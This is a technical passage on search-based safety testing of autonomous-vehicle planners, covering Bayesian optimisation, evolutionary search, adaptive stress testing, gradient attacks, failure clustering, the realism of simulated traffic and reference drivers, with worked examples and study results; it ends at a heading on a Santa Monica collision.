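Importance sampling works badly when a planner has a weakness that nobody suspects, such as the cut-in that made the true crash rate two and a half times the estimate. Engineers can look for such weaknesses with an algorithm that searches for any behaviour that leads to a crash, regardless of how often that behaviour occurs in traffic.

### Testing as a search problem

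Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the problem for cars, aircraft and similar machines. They treat the planner as a black box, which means that the engineer can run it in any scenario but does not use its internal workings. Each simulation of a scenario $x$ returns a danger score $g(x)$, and the algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next scenario. A common score is the minimum distance with its sign reversed, so that closer runs score higher:

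$$g(x) = -\min_t d_t(x)$$

Here $d_t(x)$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest road user at time $t$. A score of 0 means a collision.

The score has to distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. In the earlier 20-metre cut-in, the planner that brakes at 6 m/s² after one second keeps a gap of 12.9, 10.9, 7.9 and 2.8 metres when the joining car brakes at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s². The gap shrinks faster with each step, so an algorithm would try 4 m/s² next and find the crash. If the score recorded only whether the cars collided, all four runs would score the same and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing the next braking rate.

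Real planners can suddenly switch manoeuvres, so the danger score can rise, fall and rise again across the scenario space. An algorithm that only moved towards higher scores would get stuck at the first near miss whose neighbouring scenarios were all safer.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations because it tries to learn as much as possible from each one. It builds a surrogate model, a cheap statistical prediction of the danger score in scenarios that nobody has run. (The surrogate planners in few-shot testing, by contrast, are substitute drivers.) *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes such a loop for a motion planner connected to a detailed simulator of vehicle dynamics:

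1. The engineer runs a few randomly chosen scenarios and records their scores.
2. The algorithm fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far.
3. It uses the model to choose the untested scenario that looks most worth running.
4. The simulator runs that scenario, and the algorithm returns to step 2 with one more score.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. A kernel function defines the similarity of two scenarios, for example

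$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical scenarios and approaches 0 when they are much further apart than the length $\ell$. If the engineer rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the prediction for a scenario $x$ and its uncertainty are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{g}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

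The vector $\mathbf{g}$ holds the scores so far, $\mathbf{k}$ the similarity of $x$ to each tested scenario, and $K$ the similarities among the tested scenarios. After a single test at $x_1$, the predicted mean and variance reduce to $\mu(x) = k(x,x_1)\,g_1$ and $\sigma^2(x) = 1 - k(x,x_1)^2$. The model therefore predicts the measured score with no uncertainty at $x_1$, and far from $x_1$ its prediction approaches the average score with the maximum variance of 1.

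One way to choose the next scenario is the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

Suppose the model predicts a minimum distance of 2 metres for a scenario close to a known near miss, with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres. For a scenario in an unexplored region, it predicts 6 metres with an uncertainty of 3 metres. With $\kappa = 2$, the values are −2 + 1 = −1 and −6 + 6 = 0, so the algorithm runs the scenario in the unexplored region. With $\kappa = 1$, the values are −1.5 and −3, so it runs the scenario close to the near miss.

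Corso and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters and many tests. Using them to search over another driver's action at every time step is therefore impractical unless the behaviour is described with fewer parameters.

### The ETH Zurich experiment

Mondelli and colleagues at ETH Zurich use Bayesian optimisation to choose the two-coordinate goal positions described earlier. They pass each goal to ProSim, a traffic simulator trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. ProSim combines the goal with the map and the starting positions to create a driving policy for the simulated car. At every step, the policy moves that car in response to the current positions, while the planner under test replaces ProSim's plan for the ego vehicle, so the two cars can react to each other.

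The planner solves an optimisation problem at each step to reach its goal as fast as possible without colliding. It predicts that the other car will follow the centre of its lane at a constant velocity. In each test, the ego vehicle must move to the right lane of a motorway, and the other car starts in front of it, to its front right or behind it.

For each starting position, Mondelli and colleagues ran 75 simulations with goals chosen by Bayesian optimisation and 75 with goals spread evenly over the drivable area by Sobol sampling. The Bayesian search began with no previous results. It used the upper confidence bound to choose goals and a Matérn kernel, which allows the score to change less smoothly than the kernel above does.

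| Start of the other car | Method | Collisions | Mean minimum distance | Mean time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front | Spread-out | 0% | 2.72 m | 0.84 s |
| In front | Bayesian | 16% | 1.91 m | 0.53 s |
| Front right | Spread-out | 12% | 3.01 m | 1.34 s |
| Front right | Bayesian | 35% | 1.84 m | 0.66 s |
| Behind | Spread-out | 3% | 4.22 m | 1.39 s |
| Behind | Bayesian | 21% | 1.98 m | 0.63 s |

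Altogether, spread-out sampling produced about 11 collisions in 225 runs and Bayesian optimisation about 54.

When the other car starts in front or to the front right, the ego vehicle steers towards the right lane, assuming that this car will hold its speed. If the car brakes instead, for example because an animal runs onto the road, the planner has left too little room and the ego vehicle hits the car from behind. When the other car starts behind, it overtakes and merges into the right lane ahead of the ego vehicle. The planner ignores cars behind the ego vehicle, so it doesn't plan for the merge. An engineer who knew the planner's assumptions could have predicted both failures, but the search found them without that knowledge.

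A search that concentrates on danger could end up running almost the same scenario again and again. To check for this, Mondelli and colleagues measured how far apart the trajectories $\tau_i$ from the $n$ runs were:

$$\text{ASD} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} d(\tau_i,\tau_j)$$

The distance $d$ between two trajectories is the average distance between the car's positions at the same moment. The printed formula divides by twice the number of pairs, so it gives half this average, but this does not affect comparisons.

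| Start of the other car | Other car: spread-out / Bayesian | Ego vehicle: spread-out / Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 11.03 / 12.15 | 10.86 / 10.73 |
| Front right | 11.56 / 12.10 | 10.65 / 9.57 |
| Behind | 13.85 / 12.39 | 0.39 / 4.48 |

The Bayesian search varied the other car's behaviour about as much as spread-out sampling did. When the other car was behind, spread-out sampling hardly affected the ego vehicle's path, while the Bayesian search found goals that changed it. But these figures cover all 75 runs, including the safe ones, and measure how widely the paths spread across the road. They don't measure how many different weaknesses the collisions reveal.

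With the other car to the front right, the same planner crashed in 12% or 35% of runs depending only on how the goals were chosen, so the collision percentages do not estimate real-world crash rates. The 12% came from choosing goals evenly across the road surface, which real drivers do not do. Mondelli and colleagues suggest combining learned simulators with explicit models of behaviour to cover the irrational and unusual driving that their method misses.

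### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of scenarios over many generations. In each generation, the algorithm runs every scenario, selects mainly those with high danger scores, and creates new ones by crossover, which combines parts of two selected scenarios, and mutation, which changes values at random.

Suppose one parent is a cut-in with a gap of 12 metres and equal speeds, and another has a gap of 30 metres and a speed difference of 8 m/s. In both, the car cutting in brakes at 2 m/s². The planner that brakes at 6 m/s² after one second avoids a collision in both, with 10.5 and 8.5 metres to spare. A child that takes its gap from the first parent and its speed difference from the second ends in a crash.

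Evolutionary search doesn't need a smooth danger score and can vary both numbers and categories such as "left lane". However, it usually needs many simulations, and Corso and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to find the most dangerous scenario.

Kim and colleagues tested Baidu Apollo 7.0 with SafePlanner, a tool that starts from the planner's source code and so is not a pure black-box method. They extracted 80 possible transitions between Apollo's situation types, such as from lane following to a stop sign, and could test 30 of them in their simulator. They combined these with 32 behaviours of one other car travelling in the same direction, such as cutting in from the front left while slowing down, to create 712 starting scenarios.

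The evolutionary algorithm then varied the other car's position, manoeuvre and initial speed. Its danger score combined three averages over the run: the distance to the other car, the ego vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. An average distance can hide a brief near miss, but the score only guided the search. Separate checks recorded a failure if the ego vehicle collided, stayed stationary for too long or did not complete its task.

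In 20,635 tests, SafePlanner recorded 520 failures. Kim and colleagues grouped them by symptom into 156 cases and traced these to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At most 113 of the failures were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck, missed its destination or failed to carry out an emergency manoeuvre.

Some of the causes were very specific:

- Apollo allows a lane change only if the lane centres are at most 3.8 metres apart. In one test they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car never changed lane, and it gave the driver no explanation.
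- Apollo makes the car stop at a stop sign by placing a virtual wall in front of it. If the car calculates a new route after its front has crossed the line, the planner switches to lane following, which has no step for removing the wall. The car then stays there permanently.
- The car hit a stationary vehicle that it had reliably detected about 20 metres ahead. Full braking would have stopped it in about 6.5 metres, but the planner's path optimisation favoured a comfortable ride and prevented it from braking that hard.

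Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, and the resulting failures disappeared without apparent side effects. This is good evidence that they had identified those four causes correctly.

They also compared versions of the tool over nine hours each. The full tool found ten distinct faults, while random testing found four, none of them after the third hour. Removing either the evolutionary algorithm or the code-based starting scenarios reduced the number to seven, so the choice of starting scenarios seems to have mattered as much as the search. To measure coverage, Kim and colleagues excluded code that the chosen scenarios or settings could not reach. The tests ran 83.63% of the functions in the remaining code and covered 63.22% of its decision outcomes.

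### Testing several automated vehicles together

SafePlanner's other car follows a manoeuvre the algorithm chose. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the planner under test drive every car. In one example, a car avoids a scripted vehicle, but two automated cars with the same starting points and destinations collide because each keeps adjusting to the other.

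The tool EVITA uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that can optimise several objectives without combining them into one score. It maximises the number of interactions and how much they differ from those in earlier scenarios, while minimising the number of cars. EVITA counts an interaction when a car changes its planned trajectory and another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign probably caused the change. This definition is broader than two road users influencing each other, since it also includes a car stopping at a red light.

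Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also tests several automated cars but searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. They used two planners. On five motorway and suburban road networks, EVITA found more distinct types of collision with FrenetiX, a research planner. On a city street with Baidu Apollo, the results were:

| | EVITA | DoppelTest |
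|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 53 | 30 |
| Distinct types of collision | 14 | 4 |

The paper gives the time budget for Apollo as 24 hours in one place and 12 in another. The number of scenarios and the time per scenario are consistent with 12 hours.

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results support this, but on Apollo, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA and still found fewer types of collision. EVITA's advantage on Apollo must have another cause, possibly that it used fewer cars per scenario.

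### Adaptive stress testing

Bayesian and evolutionary searches usually choose a whole scenario before it starts, which becomes harder as the scenario includes more actions. Reinforcement learning instead trains an adversary, a network that controls another road user, to choose an action at each step of the scenario. The adversary bases each choice on the traffic it observes and learns from the rewards that follow.

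Adaptive stress testing is a version of this that looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. For an action $x_t$ in traffic state $s_t$, the reward is

$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

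where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a real road user would take that action. The penalty $\lambda$ is large, so the adversary first learns to cause failures. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so it then learns to prefer likely failures.

Suppose the adversary can cause a crash by braking moderately three times, each with probability 0.1, or by braking once at full force, with probability 0.0001. The log probabilities total −6.9 for moderate braking and −9.2 for full braking, so the adversary learns to brake moderately.

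The total crash rate is hard to estimate from the most likely failure path alone, because less likely paths also contribute to it. For example, a thousand other paths, each half as likely, would together contribute 500 times as much.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In its tests, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out branching sequences of actions, and did so more efficiently. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) noted in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that the earlier deep-learning method had to analyse the tested system's internal state and needed a new training run for each starting position. Their revised version addresses both weaknesses and solved previously intractable problems with a car and a crossing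 pedestrian.

Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. An engineer could use it to check for new faults after a software update.

Adaptive stress testing often finds crashes that no driver could have avoided, and it keeps finding the same types. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures.

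### Gradient attacks

If the algorithm controls the other car's steering and acceleration at each of 50 time steps, it has to choose 100 numbers. A gradient shows how a small change in each number would affect the danger score, so the algorithm can improve all 100 at once. Computing the gradient requires every step from the controls to the score to be differentiable. Neural networks and simple models of vehicle motion are differentiable, but most full simulators are not.

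Some methods leave the planner out of the gradient calculation. *KING* (2022) computes its gradients from a simple motion model instead of the full simulator. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) guides a learned traffic model to generate the movements of one chosen car, while an independent black-box planner drives the ego vehicle in nuPlan.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) calculated gradients through a copy of the planner. They attacked SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two systems that turn camera images directly into a trajectory. Rendering realistic video for one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, so repeated attacks on the whole system would take too long. They therefore copied the part of each network that plans the trajectory and trained a small adapter to supply it with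 the true positions of cars and lanes instead of images. The search for 50 scenes took about 30 processor-hours, compared with an estimated 4,300 for a search with the real planner.

The copy is only moderately accurate. On ordinary recorded driving, it predicted 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's. When Seyam and colleagues rendered the 50 attacks on each system, SparseDrive itself collided in 32 and DiffusionDrive in 26. An engineer who attacks a copy therefore has to rerun each attack on the real planner before counting it as a failure.

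The attacks captured weaknesses of the individual planners. Those on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and cars braking in front. Retraining DiffusionDrive on the attack scenes generated for it reduced its collision rate in a separate closed-loop test from 37.5% to 19.2%, compared with 30.8% after retraining on SparseDrive's scenes.

The methods require different kinds of access:

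| Method | What the simulator has to provide | What the algorithm uses from the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | A danger score for each run | Nothing beyond its driving |
| Evolutionary search | A danger score for each run | Nothing beyond its driving; SafePlanner also uses the source code |
| Adaptive stress testing | The traffic state at each step, or control of the random numbers, plus a probability for each action | Nothing beyond its driving; early deep-learning versions also used its internal state |
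| Gradients through a motion or traffic model | A differentiable model of the other car | Nothing beyond its driving |
| Gradients through the planner | A differentiable model of the other car | Its network, or an accurate copy |

### Many failures with the same cause

A failure in a closed-loop test proves that the planner has a weakness in the simulator. It does not show whether the danger is realistic or whether any driver could have avoided it. A hundred failures may also come from only a few weaknesses. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), methods that look for individual failures often end up finding just one, for example the likeliest or the worst.

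In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning against two simple motorway planners. They then replayed the adversary's recorded actions while an evolutionary algorithm varied the starting positions and speeds. This found 60–70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone, but the adversary did not react to the ego vehicle during the replays, so the additional failures are less interactive. The number of distinct failures also depends on how researchers group them.

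They turned each run into a sequence of events, such as "cut-in, brake, brake, collision". They measured the difference between two runs by counting the events one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. A clustering algorithm then grouped the failures, about 200 per planner after near-duplicates had been removed, into about 12 patterns.

| Study | Failures | Groups | Basis for grouping |
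|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 520 | 15 | Cause in the planner |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | About 200 per planner | About 12 | Sequence of manoeuvres |
| Cavaleri and colleagues, Apollo | 53 | 14 | Point, speed and angle of impact |

Grouping by cause helps developers most, because one repair may remove the whole group, but it took Kim and colleagues a lot of manual work. Grouping by impact can separate crashes that share a cause. Cavaleri and colleagues report that their collisions clustered at an angle of about 20 degrees and came from failed overtaking, so the 14 types on Apollo may reflect far fewer faults.

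A better optimiser may find more failures without finding more types of failure. Humeniuk and colleagues tested two planners and, for one of them, found 31% more failures when an evolutionary algorithm chose the starting conditions than with random selection. The number of failure patterns was not significantly higher for either planner.

Quality-diversity search aims for variety as well as effectiveness. Seyam and colleagues divided attacks into a 5 × 5 grid by the angle of approach and the time gap at contact, and kept the closest attack in each cell. This prevents one effective attack from displacing all the others during the search. But they then kept only one attack from each starting scene, so their final 50 scenes contain only part of the variety the search found.

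### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the planner is safe or because the search is weak. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning tester called MORLOT had outperformed random testing. Both testers searched for conditions that would make the driving system TransFuser collide, leave its lane or break other requirements. The researchers ran each tester 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours per run.

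They found that the original comparison had counted collisions differently for the two testers. MORLOT's count included contacts registered by the simulator's sensors. For random testing, the software used only the calculated distance between objects, which often stayed just above zero in a real collision. With sensors for both, the advantage disappeared:

| Average violations per run | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
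|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random testing, distance only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |
| Random testing, with sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |

Giamattei and colleagues then built a new agent with a single objective and a neural network that could handle continuous positions and speeds. This agent outperformed random testing, so reinforcement learning can work for this task. But an engineer should compare any search with random testing on the same budget before relying on that search's failure to find a crash.

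Another advantage of random tests is that the zero-failure bound applies when they find no failures. In the ETH Zurich experiment, spread-out sampling found no collisions in 75 runs with the other car in front. If those goals had been independent random draws, an engineer could be 95% confident that less than about 4% of the goal area leads to a collision. Bayesian optimisation found 12 collisions in the same set-up, which is consistent with a small dangerous area. If it had found none, the engineer could not have calculated the same bound, because the algorithm did not choose its goals at random.

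The engineer can still check how much of the scenario space a search left untested. One measure that Corso and colleagues describe is dispersion, the greatest distance from any point in the space to the nearest test:

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{i}\ d(x, x_i)$$

If an engineer tests the 20-metre cut-in only with the joining car braking at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s², the planner passes every test. The permitted range extends to 6 m/s², so the dispersion is 3 m/s², and every crash occurs in the untested part of the range. With many parameters, dispersion is hard to calculate and can stay large even after a thorough search.

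## Checking that a simulated danger is realistic and avoidable

A crash in simulation counts against the planner only if real road users could behave as the simulated ones did and a feasible, lawful response would have prevented it. Simulators produce many crashes that fail one of these conditions because of how they move the other cars, even when testers aren't searching for dangerous scenarios.

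### An audit of 51 low scores

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of bad results on nuPlan. They ran PDM-Closed on Val14, a standard set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenarios, and examined the 51 scenarios where it scored below 60%.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
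| An object suddenly appeared and made a collision imminent | 7 |
| A simulated driver behaved unsafely, for example by running a red light | 8 |
| The planner made a basic error, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| The ego vehicle collided with a pedestrian | 6 |
| The ego vehicle collided with another car during a merge | 4 |

Of the 51 low scores, 20 came from failures of the simulation itself and eight involved an unrealistically dangerous simulated driver, so more than half are not evidence about the planner. The ten collisions with pedestrians and merging cars are also doubtful, because the pedestrians were repeating recorded movements and the merging cars could not react to a vehicle in the next lane. Only the remaining 13 cases, which were basic errors, were clearly the planner's fault.

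The audit covers only low scores, so engineers won't notice when a simulated driver raises the planner's score by making room too readily.

### How each kind of simulated road user misleads

Cars in replayed traffic cannot respond to the planner, so replay favours planners that drive much like the recorded driver and tends to penalise cautious ones. *CaRL* (2025) notes that even staying stationary can lead to collisions.

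The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does react, but only to the car ahead. It calculates acceleration from the car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $s_0$ the smallest acceptable gap, $T$ the desired time gap, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable braking rate. No term refers to neighbouring lanes.

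Suppose an IDM car is driving at 25 m/s on an open road, with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum gap of 2 metres and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². While the ego vehicle moves over from the next lane, the IDM car keeps accelerating at 0.5 m/s². Once the simulator treats the ego vehicle as the car ahead, 10 metres away and at the same speed, the formula gives a braking rate of 15 m/s², almost twice what an ordinary car can achieve. A human driver would probably have slowed down earlier and more gently.

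Simulated cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) can make a planner look better or worse than it is. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) points out that a planner can exploit the passivity of IDM cars by forcing its way in. At junctions, IDM cars can make a planner look worse. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) shows one following its lane centre into the ego vehicle's path, where a human driver would have steered around the ego vehicle or yielded.

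Learned traffic models are neural networks that imitate recorded driving. SMART, the model that Hagedorn and colleagues added to nuPlan, represents movement as a sequence of half-second pieces chosen from a set of 1,024. It predicts each car's next piece much as a language model predicts the next word. Peng and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into plausible paths. Cars controlled by these models can change lane, yield and swerve, but they rarely do anything unusual. Small errors can also build up until a car leaves the road or hits another for no reason.

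Adversarial agents have the opposite bias, because an algorithm chooses their behaviour for the trouble it causes. Some of the resulting crashes are unavoidable.

Hallgarten and colleagues wanted varied and reasonable behaviour in interPlan, their benchmark of difficult scenarios, and did not try to reproduce real traffic. Some of its IDM drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while assertive ones react only once it has fully merged. Pedestrians step out when the ego vehicle approaches, so that the planner always has a chance to respond.

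### Measuring realism

To measure realism, researchers compare simulated traffic with recordings. Peng and colleagues collected the times to collision from each and compared the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The measure is 0 if the distributions are identical. Other measures were the variety of the cars' paths and how often cars left the road or collided. The same learned planner drove the ego vehicle in each eight-second simulation.

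| Traffic | Divergence in time to collision | Variety of paths | Off the road | Collisions among other road users | Collisions with the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | – | 0.988 | 4.36% | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 0.0615 | 0.841 | 0% | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| Diffusion model that does not react | 0.0620 | 0.979 | 10.18% | 0.68% | 8.92% |
| Peng and colleagues' reactive model | 0.0149 | 0.987 | 4.79% | 0.44% | 1.45% |

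The reactive model comes closest to the recording on nearly every measure. Peng and colleagues treat lower rates of collisions and road departures as better, but a realistic simulation should match the recording. The recorded vehicles are unlikely to have actually collided in 0.40% of cases, so most of those collisions are probably errors in the measured positions or sizes. IDM's lower rate therefore isn't more realistic.

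The comparison makes the learned model look more realistic than it is, for two reasons. First, only the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle are reactive. The rest repeat the recording, which pulls the averages towards it. Second, the divergence is insensitive to rare events, so a simulator could leave out every near miss and still look realistic. If real drivers had a time to collision below one second in 0.1% of moments and simulated drivers never did, but the distributions otherwise matched, the divergence would be less than 0.0004, compared with 0.0149 for the best model.

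### What learned traffic does to planner scores

Peng and colleagues ran the same planners in IDM traffic and in learned traffic. They used a random set of nuPlan scenarios and a hard one:

| Ego vehicle | Random set: IDM / learned traffic | Hard set: IDM / learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 / 94.3 | 68.8 / 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 / 90.6 | 75.2 / 67.3 |
| IDM as planner (rules) | 72.4 / 70.8 | 62.3 / 57.5 |
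| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 / 88.5 | 68.8 / 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 / 85.0 | 60.3 / 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 / 66.3 | 52.4 / 51.1 |

On the hard set, PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by six points in IDM traffic but loses to it by eight in learned traffic. The hard set contains the scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored lowest, so it is biased against that planner in both kinds of traffic. The change from one kind of traffic to the other is therefore more informative than the scores in either one alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners benefit from realistic traffic, though RasterModel's scores fell slightly.

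Better interaction may not be the only reason for the higher scores. The recorded human drive scores 94.3 in learned traffic on the random set, close to the 93.5 that Le Large and colleagues list for human drives in fully replayed traffic on nuPlan. Since many cars in nuPlan-R repeat the recording, a planner that imitates the recorded driver has an advantage, as it would in a full replay.

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners with SMART controlling the other simulated vehicles instead of IDM, and nearly all scores fell. Planners that imitate human driving lost points mainly in simple scenarios, and rule-based planners mainly in harder ones. Many planners improved in lane changes and turns, where IDM cars had been especially unresponsive. Planners trained in closed loop performed best and most consistently.

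Both studies found that rule-based planners score lower when difficult interactions become more realistic. Their results differ on whether learned planners score higher overall, perhaps because of the replayed cars in nuPlan-R. Neither study compares its scores with the same planners' driving on real roads, so it isn't clear which traffic model gives the better ranking.

### Drunk, distracted and panicking drivers

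A model of likely behaviour learns mostly from attentive, sober drivers because they make up most of the recordings. A simulator can then remove the unusual behaviour the model did learn by always selecting the most probable next movement, as Hagedorn and colleagues do to make results repeatable. If 90% of drivers in a situation would brake gently, 9% would hold their speed and 1% would accelerate, every simulated driver brakes gently.

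Choosing movements at random in proportion to their probability would bring back single odd moves, but not necessarily long lapses. Suppose a driver fails to react to brake lights in one of every 100 half-second steps. If the model drew each step independently, a two-second lapse would require four such steps in a row, with a probability of one in 100 million. Real lapses are far more common because a driver looking at a phone usually keeps looking at it for a while.

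SMART's predictions depend on the previous second of movement, so its steps aren't independent. But its input contains only positions and a map, not whether a driver is drunk or using a phone. One second of a drunk driver's weaving may look like ordinary drift within the lane.

Models have difficulty learning how drivers panic because recordings contain few emergencies. Steering a trained model towards extreme behaviour doesn't always work either. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tried to make a diffusion model's cars dangerous while the model was generating their paths. Each later denoising step pulled the cars back towards normal driving, so the researchers now edit the finished paths.

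Engineers can build a simulated distracted driver by hand, for instance by giving it traffic positions that are two seconds old. This tests how the planner responds to distracted drivers, but to estimate a crash rate, engineers also need to know how often real drivers are distracted for that long.

### When a braking car leaves enough room

Whether a crash is avoidable can depend on a few metres. In the cut-in from the slip road, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, and the other car enters its lane 5 m/s slower and brakes at 4 m/s². If the ego vehicle starts braking after time $t$, the smallest gap that prevents a collision is

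$$g = \Delta v\,t + \tfrac12 a_o t^2 + \frac{(\Delta v + a_o t)^2}{2(a_e - a_o)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the initial closing speed, $a_e$ the ego vehicle's braking and $a_o$ the other car's. The first two terms are the distance lost before the ego vehicle brakes, and the last is the distance lost until the speeds match. The formula applies if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the other car and both are still moving when their speeds match.

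If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² after one second, it needs 5 + 2 + 81/8 = 17.1 metres. The planner from the earlier examples brakes at only 6 m/s² and needs 27.3 metres.

| Gap | Planner brakes at 6 m/s² | Ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Collision | Collision | Unavoidable by braking |
| 20 m | Collision | 2.9 m to spare | Avoidable |
| 30 m | 2.8 m to spare | 12.9 m to spare | No collision |

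The planner's crash at 20 metres counts against it, but the crash at 15 metres counts only if the ego vehicle could have changed lane or should have slowed down beforehand.

A common shortcut compares stopping distances. Zeng and colleagues calculate the required gap as

$$\max\left(2\text{ m},\ t\,v_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2a_e} - \frac{v_o^2}{2a_o}\right)$$

where $v_e$ and $v_o$ are the two cars' speeds. With the numbers above, the ego vehicle needs 86.3 metres to stop and the other car 78.1, so a gap of 8.1 metres appears to be enough. At 15 metres, however, the cars collide while both are still moving. The shortcut fails here because the ego vehicle brakes harder than the car ahead, so the gap is smallest before they stop. Zeng and colleagues avoid this error when they check that a cut-in leaves enough room, because they assume braking at 4.5 m/s² for both cars.

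Steering can prevent crashes that braking cannot. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) insert a threatening vehicle into a recorded scene and use a path-planning algorithm to look for an escape by braking or steering. They discard scenarios in which another car approaches head-on and there is no escape by steering.

The steering escapes begin about 25 metres before the conflict and the braking escapes use a threshold of 15 metres, regardless of when a driver could first have noticed the danger. The algorithm also uses the threat's whole path, including its future movement, to calculate the escape. A driver may therefore not have been able to choose that escape at the time.

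### Reference drivers

A reference driver is a model of how quickly and how hard a competent human would have responded. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses one to separate the crashes a system must prevent from those it need not. Its competent and careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². In a cut-in, the 0.4 seconds begin when the other car's centre has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.

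Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends heavily on when that clock starts. In the cut-in above, if it starts when the other car enters the ego vehicle's lane, this driver needs a gap of 27.6 metres and would crash at 20 metres. If it starts half a second earlier, the driver needs only 17.2 metres, so the planner should also be able to avoid a crash at 20 metres.

Waymo's older reference driver is called NIEON, which stands for a human who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", according to a news report on techyes.pages.dev. The report calls this driver a virtual superhuman because real drivers get tired and distracted.

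How good a reference driver should be depends on its purpose. An always-attentive driver is a demanding standard for showing that automated cars are safer than the drivers they replace, since a planner that falls slightly short of it may still be safer than most people. But it may be too lenient a standard for finding faults in a planner. A computer that begins full braking at 8 m/s² after 0.2 seconds needs only 5.3 metres in the cut-in above. An engineer who excused every crash that a human could not have prevented would therefore miss the crashes that only a computer could have prevented.

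A reference driver can also set too low a standard if it takes over in the middle of a conflict, because it inherits the ego vehicle's speed and position even if a careful driver would have slowed down before any danger appeared. *Waymo Says It Built A Better Benchmark For Comparing Robotaxis To Humans* describes a newer model, the Reference Driver, that simulates what a human expects and how surprised they are as a situation develops. The model covers both how a person would approach the conflict and how they would react at the last second.

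### The collision in Santa Monica

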